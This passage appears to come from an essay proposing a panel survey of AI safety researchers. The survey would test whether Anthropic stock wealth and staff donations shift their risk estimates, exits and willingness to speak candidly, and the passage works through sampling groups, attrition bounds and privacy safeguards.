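The study should begin with a list of everyone who had a paid job or grant in AI safety on 30 November 2025, just before the discussion began. Archived staff pages, grant databases and the author lists of papers would supply most of the names. A researcher who worked from the staff pages of 2027 would miss everyone who had left by then, and so would find an exit rate of zero, whatever the true rate. The field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, so one small team could compile the list in a few months.

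A second list should record people who enter the field later and the month each started. They should answer the same questions as soon as they arrive, because newcomers' views can change quickly once they join a community.

### Shareholders, likely grantees and everyone else

The researcher should then assign each person on the first list to one of three groups, using only information from before the list's date.

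- **Shareholders** owned Anthropic stock or had a right to it.
- **Likely grantees** worked on philanthropic money, at organisations that accept donations from AI company staff.
- **Neither** covers the rest, such as researchers on university or government salaries.

The second group should not be defined by who receives a grant in 2027, because donors may prefer to fund people whose views are already moving towards their own. A change that began before the grants would then look like an effect of them.

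Organisations' own donation rules help sort researchers into exposed and comparison groups. The evaluator METR told Transformer that it doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives and had declined other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI does accept money from large AI companies. If donations influence beliefs, researchers at organisations that take the money should change their views more than researchers at those that refuse it. However, the organisations that refuse may attract more independent-minded people. They could also benefit indirectly if other funders move money to them once Anthropic's donors are supporting the organisations that accept it.

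The groups also differ in their starting beliefs. Transformer says that little of the money is likely to go to campaigns such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI's staff would therefore fall into the "neither" group, and their views are far from those of Anthropic's shareholders. The comparison assumes parallel trends, but people with such opposed views may react differently to the same news about AI.

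Inside information is a more serious problem, since Anthropic's staff see new models before the public does. If their estimates of AI risk rise in 2027, the reason could be an unreleased model rather than their wealth. Comparing four kinds of people would help separate these explanations.

| | Sees Anthropic's unreleased models | Doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| **Large shareholding** | Long-serving staff | Former staff, early backers |
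| **Little or no shareholding** | Recent hires | Most other researchers |

If wealth changes beliefs, former staff should move in the same direction as long-serving staff. If the models change them, recent hires should move with the long-serving staff and former staff shouldn't. Former staff are an imperfect comparison because some left after disagreeing with the company. Early backers who work in AI safety would be a useful check, since they also have the money and an outsider's view, though there may be few of them.

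### What to ask, and when

AI researchers' forecasts of powerful AI moved 13 years earlier after ChatGPT, while their median estimate of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, so the survey needs questions on both. It should ask, in the same wording every time, for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 and the probability that it will be able to do every task better than people by 2030 and by 2040. Probabilities for fixed years are better than median dates because the identity holds exactly for them.

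The answers would be easier to interpret if respondents also estimated the probability of a catastrophe unrelated to AI and said how much they trust Anthropic to handle dangerous AI. The first question would allow the same within-person comparison as LEAP's ninth survey. The second would help because a shareholder's new wealth is hardly evidence about how dangerous AI is, so it may affect trust in the company more than the estimate of risk.

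Survey rounds in January and March 2027 would come before the main lock-up ends, and rounds in June and December would follow it. Researchers should record exits and entries every month, including between surveys, since the date of an exit can show its cause. If four shareholders a month leave the field during the winter and twelve a month leave after the lock-up ends, the money is the most likely reason, because the lock-up ends on a contractual date that does not depend on what any of these people think about AI.

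The share sale's effect on departures is harder to predict than that of the lost FTX grants. People who are likely to receive grants should be more inclined to stay in the field, but shareholders may retire or leave Anthropic to fund or run AI safety projects. The study should record leaving for such projects as a change of employer. Anthropic has 5,300 staff, most of whom presumably don't work on safety. If 1% of the total moved from other work into safety organisations, the field would gain 53 people, or about 5% of its 2025 workforce.

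### How much a panel gains over separate samples

Asking the same people twice also makes the estimate more precise. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's answers, assumed equal in both rounds, and *r* the correlation between a person's two answers. The variance of one person's change is

σ² + σ² − 2rσ² = 2(1 − r)σ²

Averaging over *n* people and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average change:

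**Standard error = √(2(1 − r)/n) standard deviations**

With two separate samples of *n* people each, the answers are uncorrelated and the standard error is √(2/n). For *r* = 0.7, the panel's standard error is √0.3 ≈ 0.55 times as large.

| 100 people in each round | Standard error | 95% margin, if σ is 25 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, r = 0.7 | 0.077 standard deviations | ±3.8 points |
| Separate samples | 0.141 standard deviations | ±6.9 points |

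Separate samples would need about 333 people each to match a panel of 100. In a field of 1,100, the smallest exposure group has perhaps a few hundred people, so a sample that size could require all of them.

Comparing groups is less precise. With 100 shareholders and 100 people in the "neither" group, the margin of error on the difference between their changes is 5.4 points. The study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8 points. For comparison, AI researchers' mean estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome fell by 5 points between 2022 and 2023.

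Extra survey rounds help when there are no more people to survey. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.7, averaging two answers from before the lock-up ends and two from after has the same effect as doubling the sample, and reduces the smallest detectable difference to about 5.4 points. The real gain would be somewhat smaller, because answers given two months apart tend to be more alike than answers given a year apart.

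Even so, the study would miss a small effect on beliefs. The researcher should therefore report a null result on beliefs with its margin of error, and not claim that money has no effect on them. The membership figures would be much more reliable, because the researcher can trace almost everyone's job whether or not they answer a survey.

### Finding the people who leave

Suppose the list has 1,000 people, whose average estimate of AI risk is 24% at the start. A year later, 850 remain and their average is 25%. The other 150 have left, and nobody asks them again. Their later average could be anything from 0 to 100, so the average for the original 1,000 lies somewhere between

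0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 0 = 21.25% and 0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 100 = 36.25%

The range is 15 points wide, one for each percent who left, and a larger sample would not narrow it. The researcher can't even tell whether the original members became more worried.

Now suppose 75 of the leavers answer, with an average of 15%. If the other 75 could hold any opinion, the range halves to 7.5 points, from 22.4% to 29.9%. That range stands if the first 75 were the people who replied to an email sent to all 150, because those who didn't reply may well think differently. If the researcher instead drew 75 names at random and all of them answered, they represent the rest. The estimate is then 0.85 × 25 + 0.15 × 15 = 23.5%, with a margin of error from the random draw of about 0.6 points.

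In practice, some of the 75 will refuse. If 60 answer, the other 15 represent 30 leavers, or 3% of the original list, and the range is 3 points plus sampling error. Spending the whole follow-up budget on phone calls and generous payments for a random half is therefore better than sending everyone a reminder. The researcher should also use the first survey to ask for a personal email address and permission to write again, because people lose their work addresses when they leave.

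### When one group loses more people than the other

If researchers can't reach enough leavers, they have to compare stayers, and the two groups of stayers may contain the four kinds of member in different proportions. Suppose 80% of shareholders and 90% of the less exposed group remain in the field. If the money doesn't make anyone stay who would otherwise have left, then 10 of every 90 less exposed stayers would have left if they had been shareholders.

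Nobody can identify that ninth, but the economist David Lee proposed a way to bound the error. The researcher compares the groups twice, first without the ninth of the less exposed stayers who have the highest outcome values, then without the ninth who have the lowest. The true effect on people who would stay at either level of exposure lies between the two results.

Suppose two groups each start with 100 people. In the less exposed group, 90 stay. Of those, 10 raise their estimates of AI risk by 10 points, 10 lower theirs by 10 points and 70 don't change theirs. In the exposed group, 80 stay, and their estimates fall by an average of 2 points.

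| Less exposed stayers | Their average change | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0 | −2 |
| Without the 10 highest | −1.25 | −0.75 |
| Without the 10 lowest | +1.25 | −3.25 |

Here exposure lowered the estimates in both worst cases, so the researcher can be confident of the direction, apart from sampling error. Real answers would be more spread out. With the standard deviation of 25 points and the correlation of 0.7 used above, individual changes have a standard deviation of about 19 points. If these changes are normally distributed, the bounds would be about 8 points apart, too wide to confirm anything but a large effect. If exit rates differed by 2 percentage points instead of 10, the trimmed share would be much smaller and the bounds much closer together.

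The method was designed for experiments that assign exposure at random. Here the researcher would have to assume that, without the money, people who stay either way would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The method also requires the money to affect exits in only one direction. If the money lets some shareholders retire but leads others to stay because they can now fund their own research, the 10-point difference is the net of both effects, and one ninth is the wrong amount to trim. For likely grantees, the money should mainly prevent exits, so more of the exposed group would remain and the researcher would trim that group instead.

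### Predictions written down beforehand

Five questions, two exposed groups and two follow-up rounds give 20 comparisons with the "neither" group. At the usual 5% threshold, one should look significant by chance even if the money has no effect. The researcher should therefore publish the main comparison, the rule for missing answers and the expected results before the lock-up ends.

| Explanation | Shareholders | Likely grantees | Neither |
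|---|---|---|---|
| Money lets people leave | More exits after the lock-up ends | No change | No change |
| Money keeps people in work | Little change | Fewer exits, and more entrants to their organisations | No change |
| Money makes people less critical | Trust in Anthropic rises, risk estimates may fall | The same, probably to a lesser degree | No extra change |
| AI progress changes minds | Same change as other groups | Same change as other groups | Same change as other groups |

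The main comparison should be the change in shareholders' risk estimates from the two winter rounds to the two later ones, minus the same change in the "neither" group. The plan should also include a prediction about newcomers. If good salaries attract people who care less about the danger, newcomers in 2027 should give lower estimates than stayers, and the field's average could fall without anyone changing their mind.

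The plan should also cover a collapse in the share price. If Anthropic's stock lost most of its value before May, likely grantees would lose money they were counting on, as the Future Fund's grantees did. The study would use the same list, groups and questions, but reverse its predictions about grantees. Creditors reclaimed some of FTX's past grants, but Kaufman expects nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned stock, even if the whole AI industry collapsed.

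### Honest answers

The money may affect what people say about AI risk without affecting what they believe. A commenter on the EA Forum post *The funding conversation we left unfinished* warned in December 2025 that most people are very hesitant "to bite the hand that feeds them" and that organisations might avoid anything that could cost them future donations. For example, someone likely to receive a grant who privately puts the risk at 40% might answer 25% in a survey.

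Consistent understatement doesn't bias the measured change. If a respondent's true estimate is 40% but she says 25% both before and after the money arrives, the two errors cancel out and her measured change is correctly zero. But if she starts to understate only after the money arrives, the survey would record a 15-point fall in a belief that hadn't changed.

Accuracy prizes would do little to prevent this, since a question about 2050 can't be settled for decades and a prize would matter little to the many shareholders who are about to become millionaires. Survey researchers sometimes use a *list experiment* for sensitive opinions. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as that Anthropic should stop training more powerful models. The difference between the two groups' average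 counts estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and no one has to reveal their own opinion on it. But with 100 people in each half and a standard deviation of about one in the counts, the margin of error is 28 percentage points.

A simpler check is to have a random half of respondents answer anonymously, using a code they invent so that the researcher can still match their answers. If estimates fall among named respondents but not among anonymous ones, the money has probably changed what people are willing to say. This check would also detect only large differences, and some people would forget their codes. Researchers' behaviour, such as whether they continue to sign public letters that criticise AI companies, offers further evidence.

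### Respondents whom colleagues could identify

In a field this small, "former Anthropic policy researcher who left in June" may describe only one person. Published averages can also reveal individual answers, even when names are withheld. Suppose a report shows that ten shareholders at one organisation gave an average risk estimate of 20%. One resigns, and a revised table shows that the other nine's original answers average 15%. Anyone can work out that the person who left had answered 10 × 20 − 9 × 15 = 65%.

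A university with no funding from Anthropic or its shareholders should therefore hold the data. It should report only on broad groups and never publish two tables whose groups differ by only a few people. The study should exclude the seven co-founders because they are too easy to recognise. Staff of a newly public company may also need its permission to answer questions about future AI systems, and if Anthropic refused, the study would lose most of its exposed group. Former staff would be easier to recruit.

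A drawback of these precautions is that broad groups hide some of the differences the study is meant to find, such as the one between long-serving staff and recent hires. The researchers could still calculate those differences privately and publish only the estimated effects and their margins of error.

### One event is not enough

Even a precise result would describe a gradual gain in funding from a single company whose staff are unusually close to EA. We might learn little from it about a sudden loss, because a researcher without a grant may have to leave within months, while one offered a larger grant can carry on. Many other events will also affect AI in 2027, and comparison with the "neither" group removes only the effects that all groups share.

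*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* reports that OpenAI has also filed for a public sale, so there may soon be a second event to study. OpenAI's shareholders appear to have weaker ties to EA. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. If safety researchers who own OpenAI stock change their views in the same way as Anthropic's researchers, wealth is a more likely cause than anything particular to Anthropic. This comparison requires surveying OpenAI's shareholders from the first round, before they can sell.
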